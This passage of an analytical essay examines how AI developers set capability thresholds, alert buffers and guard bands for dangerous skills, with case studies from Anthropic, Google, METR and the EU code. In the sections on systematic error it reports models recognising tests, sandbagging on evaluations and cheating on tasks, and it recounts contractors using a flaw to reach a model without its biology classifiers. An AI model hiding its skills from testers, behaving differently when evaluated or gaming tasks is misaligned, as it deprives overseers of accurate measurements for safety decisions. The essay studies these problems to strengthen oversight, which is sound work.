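Anthropic then had one of its models search the saved conversations for harmful biology. The search flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and 378 came from contractors testing the model by attacking it. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the test attacks, and found a handful of conversations with possible harmful uses but no clearly concerning misuse.

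The company concluded that the gap very probably did not raise the real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short and building a weapon would take repeated help over weeks. But the average contractor had about 2,660 exchanges, so someone could have spread a long project over many short conversations. The search of the transcripts is better evidence than conversation length, although its strength depends on how much the searching model missed.

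In this case the threshold worked, but the safeguard failed. Anthropic had decided that its models needed ASL-3 protection and had built classifiers that ran on its public products, so an auditor using a checklist could have passed it. The argument in Anthropic's first Risk Report, from February 2026, also failed. The report rated the risk from its models as very low while the gap on contractors' platforms was still open, because nobody had considered those platforms as a source of risk. Anthropic has since raised that rating to low.

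A tier's requirements should therefore cover every route by which people can reach the model, including those used by contractors, testers and staff, and should make someone responsible for checking each one. A simple check is to send a test question about a dangerous pathogen through every route each day. This would probably have exposed this gap within a day, because the model would have answered. The check needs its own record, since the broken setting also stopped the normal one. But these checks only cover routes that the company knows about. In April 2026 Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors had used a flaw to get access to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks they could reach Mythos Preview, one of its most capable models, with no biological classifiers blocking their requests.

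## How far below the line to act

Building safeguards and checking every route to a model takes months, and models keep improving in the meantime. A developer that starts work only when a model crosses the threshold in testing will have a dangerous model and no protection ready. It therefore needs an alert threshold well below the real one, and must decide how wide the buffer between them should be.

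### What the buffer has to cover

Four things can use up a buffer. Skill grows between tests and keeps growing while engineers install the safeguards. After release, users get more out of a model with better prompts, better tools or a little extra training. The testers may also have failed to bring out the model's full skill.

Testers can greatly underestimate what a model can do. METR rates a model by its time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In late 2025 METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, running the model with METR's own software. With OpenAI's Codex software, the estimate was under an hour. The two sets of tasks weren't identical, but a tester who had tried only Codex would probably have underestimated the model's time horizon by more than half. Some of METR's tasks also turned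 out to be faulty, and leaving out seven of them raised the first estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes.

### A formula for growth

If skill doubles at a steady rate, a developer can calculate how much of the buffer growth will use up:

buffer factor = 2^((test interval + installation time) / doubling time)

The alert threshold is the real threshold divided by this factor. The formula adds the two periods because in the worst case a model scores just under the alert threshold, nobody tests again until the interval ends, and the safeguards then take their full installation time.

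Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's tasks, which are mostly software tasks, double about every 3.6 months. At that rate, if a developer tests every six months and needs four more to install safeguards, time horizons could grow by a factor of 2^(10/3.6), or about 6.9, before the safeguards are in place. In March 2025, METR estimated a doubling about every seven months (METR, 2026), which gives a factor of only about 2.7.

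If, for illustration, the real threshold is a horizon of 40 hours, the alert threshold is about 5.8 hours at the faster rate and about 15 at the slower one. At the faster rate, a model just under 5.8 hours in January would be followed by one at 18.5 hours in July, when the next test sets off the alert, and another at 40 hours in November, just as the safeguards are ready.

A developer that kept using the 2025 estimate would act too late. Its best model could score just under 15 hours in January, and at the faster rate its models would pass 40 hours in early June and reach 47 hours by the July test.

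The developer can narrow the buffer by testing more often or installing faster, and a month saved on either has the same effect.

| Months between tests | Months to install | Alert threshold if skill doubles every 7 months | Alert threshold if skill doubles every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 14.9 hours | 5.8 hours |
| 3 | 4 | 20.0 hours | 10.4 hours |
| 6 | 0 (safeguards already built) | 22.1 hours | 12.6 hours |
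| 1 | 1 | 32.8 hours | 27.2 hours |

The formula is reliable only if the trend estimate is accurate. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes a forecast made on 14 January that the best horizon would rise from about five hours to about 24 by the end of 2026. By 5 March, METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months after the five-hour model. Cotra doesn't take the figure literally, since its 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. At face value, though, it implies a doubling every two months, which would put the ten-month buffer factor above 30. Two data points are too few to set a buffer, but a developer should recalculate it whenever new results come in and lean towards the faster estimate.

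The doubling time is steadier than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous reanalysis (ErnestScribbler, 2026), allowed for uncertainty about how long people take over each task and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. In the example, that keeps the factor between about 5.8 and 8.5. But a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This matters a lot if the 40 hours came from a study of real attacks, but less if the developer sets its threshold using the same tasks, because the error then affects both the model's score and the threshold.

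The formula covers only growth, so its result has to be multiplied by a factor for each of the other gaps. As a made-up example, suppose better tools after release add 50% to a model's skill, and testers bring out only half of what it can do. The factor becomes 6.9 × 1.5 × 2, or about 21, and the alert threshold drops to 1.9 hours.

### What a time horizon leaves out

Time horizons suit this arithmetic because METR has years of results, but like Magic's programming score, they measure danger only indirectly. For example, METR lists rebuilding a Flash video game by interacting with it as a task that takes an expert more than 20 hours, and a model that can do this isn't necessarily a danger to a hospital. A developer that sets a threshold at 40 hours needs a threat model that explains why the danger starts there.

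A time horizon is also based on a 50% success rate. At an 80% success rate, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon was only about 30 minutes. A gang that can attack thousands of hospitals may accept a tool that usually fails, but an attacker with only one attempt needs a reliable one.

Equal multiples of time aren't equal steps in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Above half an hour, the relationship between time and difficulty is fairly regular, so a buffer factor makes sense for a 40-hour threshold. The same factor would give much less warning for a 30-minute threshold.

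Most of the evidence comes from tasks whose answers a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Dangerous skills that depend on judgment may therefore improve more slowly than programming. Laboratory skills may follow a different trend, so a developer with a biology threshold can't simply use the 3.6 months. Even for software, there is little evidence on long tasks. As of January 2026, METR had measured how long people take on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest.

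### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

In its first policy, from September 2023, Anthropic aimed to design its tests to trigger at one-sixth of the "effective compute" at which it expected danger. Effective compute is roughly the computation a model would have needed if training methods had never improved, so it grows with better methods as well as bigger training runs. Anthropic promised to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even partway through training, and every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools.

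Suppose the danger began at 600 units. The tests would trigger at 100, so a model at 99 would pass, and Anthropic would test again by 396. That would leave a factor of 1.5 before the danger level, so training could continue during the tests. The buffer included no time to install safeguards because Anthropic had promised to pause training if they weren't ready.

During the pause, staff would find out whether the test had been too cautious. If the model was far below the threshold, the company would write new tests and update its policy, with the board's approval, before training resumed. If the model was close to the threshold, training would stay paused until the next level's protections were in place. If it had already passed the threshold, staff would lock down the weights and senior executives would meet to decide whether to delete them.

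But nobody could confirm the factor of six. To know that a test triggers at one-sixth of the dangerous level, a company has to predict how a skill such as designing a pathogen will grow with effective compute. Anthropic tracked effective compute through general measures, such as how well a model predicts text. These measures tend to improve smoothly with more training, but a particular dangerous skill may not.

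Anthropic dropped the numerical buffer in October 2024, saying that "the science of evaluations is not currently mature enough" to specify its size precisely. It instead required testers to match the effort that attackers would probably make, and to estimate informally how further training and research would change the results. The same revision lengthened the interval between comprehensive tests from three months to six, because quarterly testing had left teams too little time to test thoroughly and improve their methods.

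More thorough testing reduces the chance of missing a skill, but a longer interval between tests needs a wider buffer. Anthropic dropped its numerical buffer when it needed a larger one. Doubling the interval raises growth between tests from a factor of 1.3 to 1.8 with a seven-month doubling time, and from 1.8 to 3.2 with a doubling time of 3.6 months. A rough figure that Anthropic openly called a guess would have been more useful than an informal estimate, because outsiders could have seen when progress exceeded it.

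### Google's alert thresholds

Google still uses alert thresholds, though its framework gives no figure for the buffer. Only its Critical levels have them, and the lower Tracked levels don't. The procedure has five steps:

1. Google builds "early warning evaluations" from its threat models, to test how close a model is to a Critical level.
2. It sets an alert threshold meant to flag a model if the Critical level might be reached before the next full assessment. The threshold can draw on test scores, expert judgment or other information.
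3. It carries out a full assessment before a new frontier model first goes to people outside the company. After later rounds of training, staff check whether the model has improved enough to need another.
4. When a model reaches the alert threshold, staff judge how near it is to the Critical level and how much risk it poses, with help from outside experts if needed. They use this to write a response plan.
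5. Most plans apply safeguards. If staff find the risk acceptable and the model still distant from the Critical level, the plan may move the alert threshold instead.

Google can also test more often or adjust the threshold if faster progress makes the buffer too thin. This flexibility matters because Google times its full assessments to releases, not to a fixed schedule, so the test interval in the formula can vary.

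It is reasonable for Google to be able to move an alert threshold, since some alerts will be false alarms. A model might pass 5.8 hours because it is good at building websites, while experts find it hopeless at attacking networks. But moving the threshold from 5.8 to 10 hours gives up 2.8 months of warning if skill doubles every 3.6 months, and a company under pressure to release could move it every time a model reached it. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed the same correction only after a formal policy update, which the clause that gives Google this power doesn't require. Google could at least record how many months of warning each move gives up and what evidence justified it.

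For AI research, Google has a better way to narrow the gap left by poor testing. It assumes that no outsider will put much more effort into using its models for machine-learning research than Google does, so it can use its own record of how much the models speed up its work. It has no comparable record for weapons or cyberattacks, where attackers may try harder than the testers did.

### Safety margins in the EU code

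The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires companies that sign it to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable, but it doesn't say how large the margin should be. The margin has to suit the risk and allow for capabilities that improve after the assessment, tests that don't show everything a model can do, and safeguards that people get around. Companies should also consider how accurate similar assessments have been.

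That list omits installation time, but a company can account for it using the code's forecasting rule. According to the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a company can estimate when it will reach a new tier as a range of dates or a set of probabilities, as long as it states its assumptions. A company that expects to reach the tier between June and December, and needs four months to install safeguards, should start installing them in February. The code also requires lighter tests between full assessments, at trigger points that a company can define by time, computing power, stage of development or who has access. These tests shorten the interval between tests without requiring more full assessments.

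CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers it critical that companies define their risk tiers in advance, so they can't change how much risk they tolerate just before a release. But companies also choose their own margins, and a company in a hurry could justify a thin one.

### Whether anyone can know how far away the danger is

In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue that companies don't know enough to rely on such distances. The essay reviews five company frameworks published between December 2023 and March 2025. They wrote it for a series published by the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), but it presents their own views, not those of MIRI as a whole.

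Their main argument is that a test shows only the minimum a model can do. An alert threshold works only if the tests detect the skill, and in their view Google's framework made no allowance for tests that miss it. A capable model might also hide its skill on purpose. No one knows how often to test, because a skill could appear suddenly. In its first framework, OpenAI promised to test whenever effective compute more than doubled. The authors say this amounts to hoping that a 1.5-fold increase never unlocks anything dangerous. They add that skills improve together, so a model that crosses one listed threshold may have crossed others that no one thought to list.

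They are right that evaluations can't establish upper bounds on capabilities or reliably forecast them. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) reaches the same conclusion, and Anthropic conceded in its 2023 policy that nobody could truly put an upper bound on what a model can do.

A developer can argue that it doesn't need to know the exact limit if even a pessimistic forecast falls well short of the danger. METR made this argument about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It took a pessimistic combination of growth rate and current skill, assumed that OpenAI might have had an equally capable model 60 days earlier, and projected six months ahead, which gave a horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR thought most reasonable versions of the calculation would stay below 20 hours, which it still considered too low for a model to speed up AI research tenfold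 or to survive on its own while people tried to shut it down. In its experience, models also do worse in real settings than on tests. Some that solved hour-long programming problems made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine.

METR acknowledged several limits to this reply. It couldn't rule out a sudden break in the trend, and it relied on assurances from OpenAI that it hadn't verified, including that nobody had artificially suppressed the model's skills. The forecast also turned out to leave little margin. By early March, METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours, although that was a rival's model and the estimate was very uncertain. So the argument is fairly good for a skill with years of measurements and a distant threshold, but much weaker for a model close to the line or a skill with no trend to project.

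Collman and colleagues want companies to publish the chance that a test misses a dangerous skill, the rate of false alarms they will accept in return, and how much risk they are willing to leave. A company could estimate the chance of a miss by counting how often someone later got one of its models to do something its testers had said it couldn't. If that happened with 3 models out of 20, a buffer that assumes perfect tests is too small. This count can't cover dangers that nobody has imagined, but the authors think a company should roughly estimate that risk anyway, and then either stop or explain publicly why going ahead is worth it.

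### The cost of a wide buffer

The downside of acting early depends on what the alert triggers. Closer study mostly takes up staff time, but safeguards also burden users. In the flaw-finding example, safeguards on the two weakest systems did more harm than good. A biology filter that starts too early blocks students and vaccine researchers while stopping very few attackers. The EU code encourages methods that reduce biological risks "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities", though it says this precision takes more effort.

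Anthropic once set a threshold too low. Under its 2023 policy, a model needed ASL-3 protections if it succeeded half the time on tasks meant to show early signs that it could copy itself and survive without human help. In October 2024 the company decided that this level of skill didn't justify ASL-3 protections and turned the threshold into a checkpoint. When a model reaches the checkpoint, staff test it further and speed up their work on stronger safeguards.

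A very wide buffer would set off the alert long before a model reached the line. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would have set off the 1.9-hour alert in late 2025. A year later, Kinniment and colleagues found that public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, still short of the 40-hour line. If the alert had switched on full safeguards, users would have lived with them for a year while no public model had reached the line. Nearly every new frontier model would also have set off the alert, and staff would soon have started ignoring it. But a developer that did nothing until its model reached 27 hours would have only about two months left before the line, half the time it needs to install the safeguards.

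A developer can avoid most of this drawback by using two marks. In the example, it would start building safeguards at 5.8 hours and switch them on at 12.6 hours. The second mark can be higher because, once the safeguards are built, the buffer only has to cover the six months between tests. If the developer then tested every month, it could leave them off until 33 hours. Both marks would have to be lower if the testers were missing part of the model's skill.

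## What to do when a test result falls near the line

Suppose a developer switches on safeguards once a model can pass half of all hacking tasks of a certain kind. Its testers give a new model 50 of these tasks, and it passes 22, or 44%, which is under the line. But the model might have passed 26 if it had been given a different set of 50 tasks, or more time on the same set.

The chance selection of tasks for a test causes random error, which is about as likely to raise a score as to lower it and shrinks as the test grows. A time limit that is too short causes systematic error, which pushes every score in the same direction. Making the test bigger without changing the time limit leaves this error in place and makes the testers more confident in the wrong result.

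### Random error

The usual measure of random error is the standard error, which is roughly the typical distance between a score and the model's true pass rate:

standard error = √(pass rate × (1 − pass rate) / number of tasks)

The standard error for 22 passes out of 50 is about 7 percentage points. A 95% range extends about two standard errors on either side of the score, so this model's true pass rate could be anywhere from 30% to 58%. The standard error for 220 passes out of 500 is 2.2 points.

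The formula assumes that the tasks are unrelated, and often they aren't. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, looked at a reading test called DROP, which has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. A model that misunderstands a passage tends to get several questions about it wrong, so those questions provide less evidence than as many unrelated ones would. When Miller allowed for this, the standard error for one of Anthropic's models was 1.34 points, about three times the 0.44 that the simple formula gives.

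If the tasks come in equal groups, the corrected standard error is the simple standard error multiplied by √(1 + (m − 1) × r), where m is the number of tasks in each group and r is the correlation between results in the same group, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Suppose the 50 hacking tasks use ten practice networks, with five tasks per network, and r is 0.5. The standard error rises from 7 points to 12. If the developer writes 450 more tasks for the same ten networks, the standard error falls only to 11, because the test still covers only ten networks.

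Repeating the same tasks has a similar limit. In one of Miller's examples, the chance of success on each task is spread evenly from 0 to 100%. With 50 such tasks, running each one four times instead of once cuts the standard error from 7 points to 5, but no number of repeats can get it below about 4. Running 150 different tasks once each also brings it down to about 4. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing test results, warns that testers who count every repeat as a new task will understate the error.

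Trials with people have larger random errors because each participant is expensive, which keeps the trials small. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to attempt tasks that model how a scientist builds a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use leading AI models without the usual biology filters, and the rest had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. These results are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6.

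The researchers then pooled the results from all five tasks and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The main result showed no significant difference, but this doesn't show that the models were under a line. If the line were a doubling of success, a simple reading of the pooled range gives roughly a 13% chance that the models had crossed it. The researchers would have needed more than 400 people in each group to reliably detect a rise in success from 5% to 10%.

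### Systematic error

Weak elicitation is the best-measured kind of systematic error. Testers usually limit how many tokens a model can use on a task. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that models solved about 8% of AISI's narrow hacking tasks only when they could use 10 million tokens or more. When the limit rose from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million, the length of task that the best models could complete 80% of the time rose from about 2 hours to about 14.

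Testers can't correct for a limited compute budget by adding the same amount to every score. On a test of medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) covers seven benchmarks and finds that typical budgets understate performance by a meaningful amount in mathematics and hacking, but by much less in some other fields. Testers can check for this by raising the budget until the score stops rising. If the score is still rising when the test ends, it is only a minimum estimate of what the model can do.

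A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. Given one transcript of each kind, the weakest models would rate the test as more test-like 76% of the time and the best model 89%, where guessing would give 50%. Each company's newest model did better than its older ones. This shows that models can recognise tests when asked, but not that they do so unprompted or behave differently as a result.

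*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports mixed evidence on whether models act on a suspicion that they are being tested. One team found that models' remarks about being tested had little effect on their results. Another found that such remarks made the model Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests on a safety test. A refusal counts as a failure on a capability test, so a model that refuses more when it suspects a test will look less capable than it is. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue a verdict on a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

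Sandbagging is harder to catch. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, some of which held back on tests, and a second team tried to identify them. The second team classified one of the five correctly in the first round and two in the second, when it could also train the models. But training on a single correct demonstration of the task restored the full performance of every model that was holding back. This training sometimes improved the honest models too, so it couldn't reliably detect sandbagging. That matters less for a threshold, because the developer needs to know how skilled the model is, not why it first scored badly.

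The models in this experiment held back because people had trained them to, and the researchers caution that a model that does so for its own reasons may be harder to bring up to full performance. The tasks also had clear right answers, unlike many dangerous ones. Testers can also look for signs of deliberate underperformance in a model's reasoning. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped establish that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. The review also found many cases of cheating, which can inflate a score.

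A test becomes saturated when models pass nearly all of it. AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in its narrow hacking suite, which would take a person up to 12 hours. The results could show that the models had passed a line at 6 hours, but they were little evidence of whether the models had passed one at 40 hours. Writing harder tasks solves this only until models catch up. METR enlarged its own set from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026, and in November Kinniment and colleagues still described capabilities as getting harder to measure.

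Finally, a test can measure something too far from the real harm. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered biology questions and wrote code at a computer. AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, an improvement far too large to be luck. In the laboratory trial, where people had to keep cells alive and choose the right materials, any benefit was small and uncertain. A developer that relied on the computer tasks alone would probably have overestimated how much these models help a novice in a laboratory. The laboratory trial tested models from mid-2025, so a developer that applied its result to newer models could underestimate how much they help.

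| Cause of error | Usual effect on measured skill | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Few tasks, or few people in a trial | Up or down | More unrelated tasks, or more people |
| Few runs of each task | Up or down | More runs, up to a limit |
| Weak elicitation | Too low | Larger budgets, better tools, some training |
| The model recognises the test or holds back | Usually too low | Training on the task, more realistic tests |
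| Saturated test | Hides how far above the test the model is | Harder tasks |
| Test stands in poorly for the harm | Either, and often too high in biology | Trials closer to the real activity |

More testing of the same kind helps only with the first two rows. The others require a different test.

### Guard bands

Inspectors of ordinary products also must decide from imperfect measurements. Their standard international guide is JCGM 106, which the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) published as *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012). Its simplest rule is to take each measurement at face value, but this rule is wrong about half the time when a result is very close to the limit.

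The alternative is a guard band, a gap between the limit itself and the reading at which the inspector acts. Where to put the gap depends on which mistake is worse. In one of the guide's examples, the speed limit is 100 km/h and the police radar has a standard error of 2%. If the police want to be 99.9% sure a driver was speeding before they issue a ticket, they should wait for a reading of 107 km/h, which gives the driver the benefit of the doubt. A manufacturer that wants to avoid selling faulty parts puts the gap on the other side of the limit and rejects parts that measure just inside it, even though some of those parts are fine.

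Uncertainty about a dangerous AI capability should be resolved in favor of public safety, so the guard band belongs below the threshold. It resembles the buffer around an alert threshold, but the buffer mainly covers capability growth after the test, while the guard band covers error in the test score itself. A developer that has already widened its buffer to allow for weak testing should not count the same weakness again in the guard band.

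Manufacturers often use a guard band two standard errors wide, which keeps the chance of accepting a faulty item at or below 2.3%. The guide treats the choice of guard band as a business or policy decision, because it depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake.

### Choosing the cut-off from the costs

Let p be the probability that a model is over the line, given its test result. If the developer leaves the safeguards off, it risks a miss, and the expected cost is p × C_miss. If it switches them on, it risks a false alarm, and the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false. Safeguards are the cheaper choice when:

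p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

Computer scientists use the same reasoning to design programs that sort things into two groups when one kind of mistake is worse than the other. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* analyses this problem.

Suppose a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm. The cut-off for p, the probability that the model is over the line, is then 1/11, or about 0.09. The model that passed 22 of 50 tasks is 6 points below the line, with a standard error of 7. If every pass rate was equally likely before the test (a flat prior), p is about 0.20. That is above 0.09, so the safeguards go on, even though the model is probably under the line. Leaving them off would have an expected loss of 0.2 × 10 = 2, compared with 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for switching them on.

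The score is 44% in every row of this table, and the line is 50%. With 220 passes out of 500, p is about 0.004 and the safeguards stay off.

| Test | Standard error | p | Guard band | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 of 50, unrelated tasks | 7 points | 0.20 | 9 points | Safeguards |
| 220 of 500, unrelated tasks | 2 points | 0.004 | 3 points | No safeguards |
| 22 of 50, on ten networks | 12 points | 0.31 | 16 points | Safeguards |
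| 220 of 500, on ten networks | 11 points | 0.30 | 15 points | Safeguards |

The guard band is the distance below the line at which p equals 0.09. A model is exempt from the safeguards only if it passes at most 20 of 50 unrelated tasks, or at most 235 of 500.

A developer can calculate in advance how large a test it needs. On a test of 125 unrelated tasks, a score of exactly 44% would clear the line. But a model whose true pass rate is 44% will score higher than that about half the time. The developer therefore needs about 325 tasks to have an 80% chance of clearing such a model.

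Nobody knows precisely how bad a miss or a false alarm would be, but a rough idea is often enough. When p is 0.20, safeguards are the better choice if a miss is more than four times as bad as a false alarm. In the earlier flaw-finding example, the penalty was one point for unnecessary safeguards on the level 2 system, two points for missing safeguards at level 3, and seven at level 4. A p of 0.20 would therefore justify safeguards if the doubt was about level 4 but not if it was about level 3. When p is 0.004, a miss has to be roughly 250 times as bad as a false alarm to justify them. Someone who thinks a miss could kill thousands of people might well judge it to be that much worse and keep the safeguards on.

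### When the test itself is biased

These calculations cover only random error. OIML assumes that inspectors have already corrected for every significant systematic effect they know about, such as a scale that always reads two grams light. AI testers usually can't make that correction, because they know their scores are too low but not by how much.

Suppose the model that passed 220 of 500 tasks failed another 40 only because of a token limit. Those 40 are 8% of the tasks, the same share that AISI's models solved only with large budgets. Because the test was large, the testers would be almost certain that the model was below the line, but without the limit it would pass 260 tasks, or 52%, which is over the line.

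A developer can include this doubt in p. Suppose its testers think there is an even chance that their limit hid those 40 tasks. Then p is about 0.81 if it did and 0.004 if it didn't. The average is about 0.41, so the developer applies the safeguards. Running 5,000 tasks under the same limit would make p worse, at about 0.50, because it would remove almost all the random error without showing whether the limit mattered. The developer could find that out for far less money by rerunning some of the failed tasks with a much larger budget.

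### Precautionary classification

Developers rarely write down p or the two costs. Precautionary classification applies the same decision rule informally, with "cannot rule out" in place of a number. A developer can classify a model this way without believing it is over the line, just as it can switch on safeguards at p = 0.20.

No test can rule anything out completely, so the informal version needs a cut-off that specifies how confident the developer must be. With a cut-off of 0.09, the developer has ruled the capability out once it is about 91% confident that the model is under the line. If it thinks a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, it needs to be 99% confident. A company that publishes a "cannot rule out" policy without a cut-off could apply a strict standard to one model and a loose one to the next without anybody noticing.

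The classification should also be easy to reverse, because it is based on the developer's uncertainty. At p = 0.20, the safeguards have an 80% chance of being unnecessary. If unnecessary safeguards would cost $10 million in lost business, a perfect test would save $8 million on average, so the developer could sensibly spend up to that amount on it. The safeguards stay on while the tests continue, because releasing the model without them would make everyone else bear the risk.

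### Whether every new model ends up over the line

If "cannot rule out" applied whenever p was above zero, the earlier objection that precaution could turn a threshold into a "harmful" label would hold for every frontier model. With a cut-off for p, a weak model is easy to clear. A model that passes 10 of the 50 tasks has a p below 0.0001, and even if a token limit had hidden four more passes, p would be only about 0.001.

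New frontier models are often close to a threshold because developers set thresholds just above what current models can do. Several models in a row may therefore get a precautionary classification even when nothing has gone wrong. Each can still be well below the next threshold, so the higher tier still distinguishes more capable models.

The objection holds when the test is poor. Suppose testers think there is a 10% chance that a model has the skill but their test cannot detect it. Then p can't fall below 0.10, whatever the score. With a cut-off of 0.09, every model gets the safeguards, including one that fails every task. The developer is paying for tests that cannot change its decision. It would do better to admit this, make the safeguards standard for all its new models, and spend the money on a better test.

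A developer can also check whether it is being too cautious. If it classified 20 models at p = 0.20, better tests or real incidents should eventually show that about four of them were over the line. If none were, its estimates were probably too high, because correct estimates for 20 independent models would produce that result only about 1% of the time. Successive models from one company resemble each other, so the evidence would be weaker than this figure suggests, but a long run of false alarms should still lead the company to lower its estimates.

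### The developer's interest in a low score

OIML calls the chance of passing a faulty item "consumer's risk" and the chance of rejecting a good one "producer's risk", after the party that is usually harmed by each error. With AI, the developer loses sales after a false alarm, while the public suffers most of the harm from a miss. A developer that counted only its own losses might decide that a miss is just twice as bad as a false alarm. The cut-off would then rise to 0.33, and the model that passed 22 of 50 tasks would need no safeguards.

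The developer could also influence p by replacing the flat prior. It might argue that its previous model was weak and that it had expected a score of about 35%, give or take 7 points. Combining that expectation with the 44% result lowers p from 0.20 to about 0.02. An expectation of 55% would raise p to 0.46. Both are legitimate ways to use earlier evidence, but a developer that chooses between them after seeing the score can get whichever answer it wants.

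Repeated testing gives developers the same freedom. A model exactly on the line has about a 10% chance of passing 20 or fewer of 50 tasks, which would clear it. If the developer tries five different sets of 50 and reports only the lowest score, the chance rises to 41%. This can happen without anyone lying, because staff who get an unexpectedly high score will naturally look for a fault in the test, and they may not look as hard when the score is low. Such pressure has the most effect where assessments are subjective, and Google acknowledges that its own will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

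Fixing the test in advance removes many of these choices. Hong and colleagues registered their main measure before the trial, had assessors judge success without knowing who had used AI, and settled their analysis plan before they knew which group was which. A developer could record the tasks, the token limit, the number of attempts, the prior and the cut-off before testing a model. Companies have been reluctant to do this. The Future of Life Institute compared the 2025 frameworks with the EU code and found no clear mapping from Anthropic's or OpenAI's thresholds to specific tests.

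Anthropic's complaint that predefined tests go out of date is fair for tests fixed for years. A plan written a week before each model's assessment would be current and would still stop the company from choosing its method after seeing the result. A fixed threshold also has to measure what the model can do rather than how often it refuses. xAI's 2025 target, which was to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, measured refusals.

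Outside testers have less reason to want a low score, but they depend on the developer for access and often for permission to publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could freely share its overall conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. That is much better than redacting evidence without telling readers, but they still have to trust METR's judgement on the parts they can't see.

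Published error ranges let readers do some of the checking themselves. Miller recommends that developers report each score with its standard error, the number of questions and the number of groups of related questions. From "44%, standard error 7 points, 50 unrelated tasks", readers can work out that p is about 0.20 and decide for themselves how harmful each kind of wrong classification would be. The standard error doesn't include systematic error, so developers should also publish scores at several token limits. Readers could then see whether the model was still improving at the highest limit tested.

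## Three real decisions near a line, 2025 to 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI have each acted because they could not rule out that a model had crossed a line, Anthropic for biology in May 2025 and OpenAI for hacking in August 2026. In November 2026, Anthropic declared a third line met, this one for automated AI research, based on what it expected from future models.

### Biology: Claude Opus 4, May 2025

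Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with its stricter ASL-3 protections, although it had not established that the model had crossed its lower weapons threshold. That threshold covered models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background get chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic had concluded that all its earlier models fell short of it, but said it could no longer rule this capability out for Claude Opus 4.

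Part of the evidence was a trial in which people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet. Others could also use Opus 4 or a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, with the safeguards removed. According to the system card, the safety document Anthropic published with the models, plans scored an average of 25% with only the internet, 42% with Sonnet 4 and 63% with Opus 4. The average score was therefore about 1.7 times as high with Sonnet 4, and about 2.5 times as high with Opus 4, as with the internet alone.

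Anthropic released Sonnet 4 under its ordinary safeguards. The company had other evidence, but to the extent that it relied on this trial, it treated 1.7 as low enough to rule out the danger and 2.5 as too high to do so.

The trial couldn't show that Opus 4 was over the line, because it was small and measured planning, the stage of an attack where models already help most. It couldn't show that the model was safe either. A false alarm would mean unnecessary refusals for some biologists, while a miss could contribute to mass deaths, so it was right to act on a fairly low probability that the model was over the line.

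Anthropic could act on launch day because it had already built the main safeguards. It had also relaxed one requirement on 14 May, eight days before the release. The ASL-3 security standard had previously excluded only the most sophisticated insiders working for a state, but after the change it excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the weapons threat came from large numbers of people using unguarded models, which was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft. That argument is reasonable, but relaxing the requirement so soon before it took effect makes it look as if Anthropic couldn't meet it.

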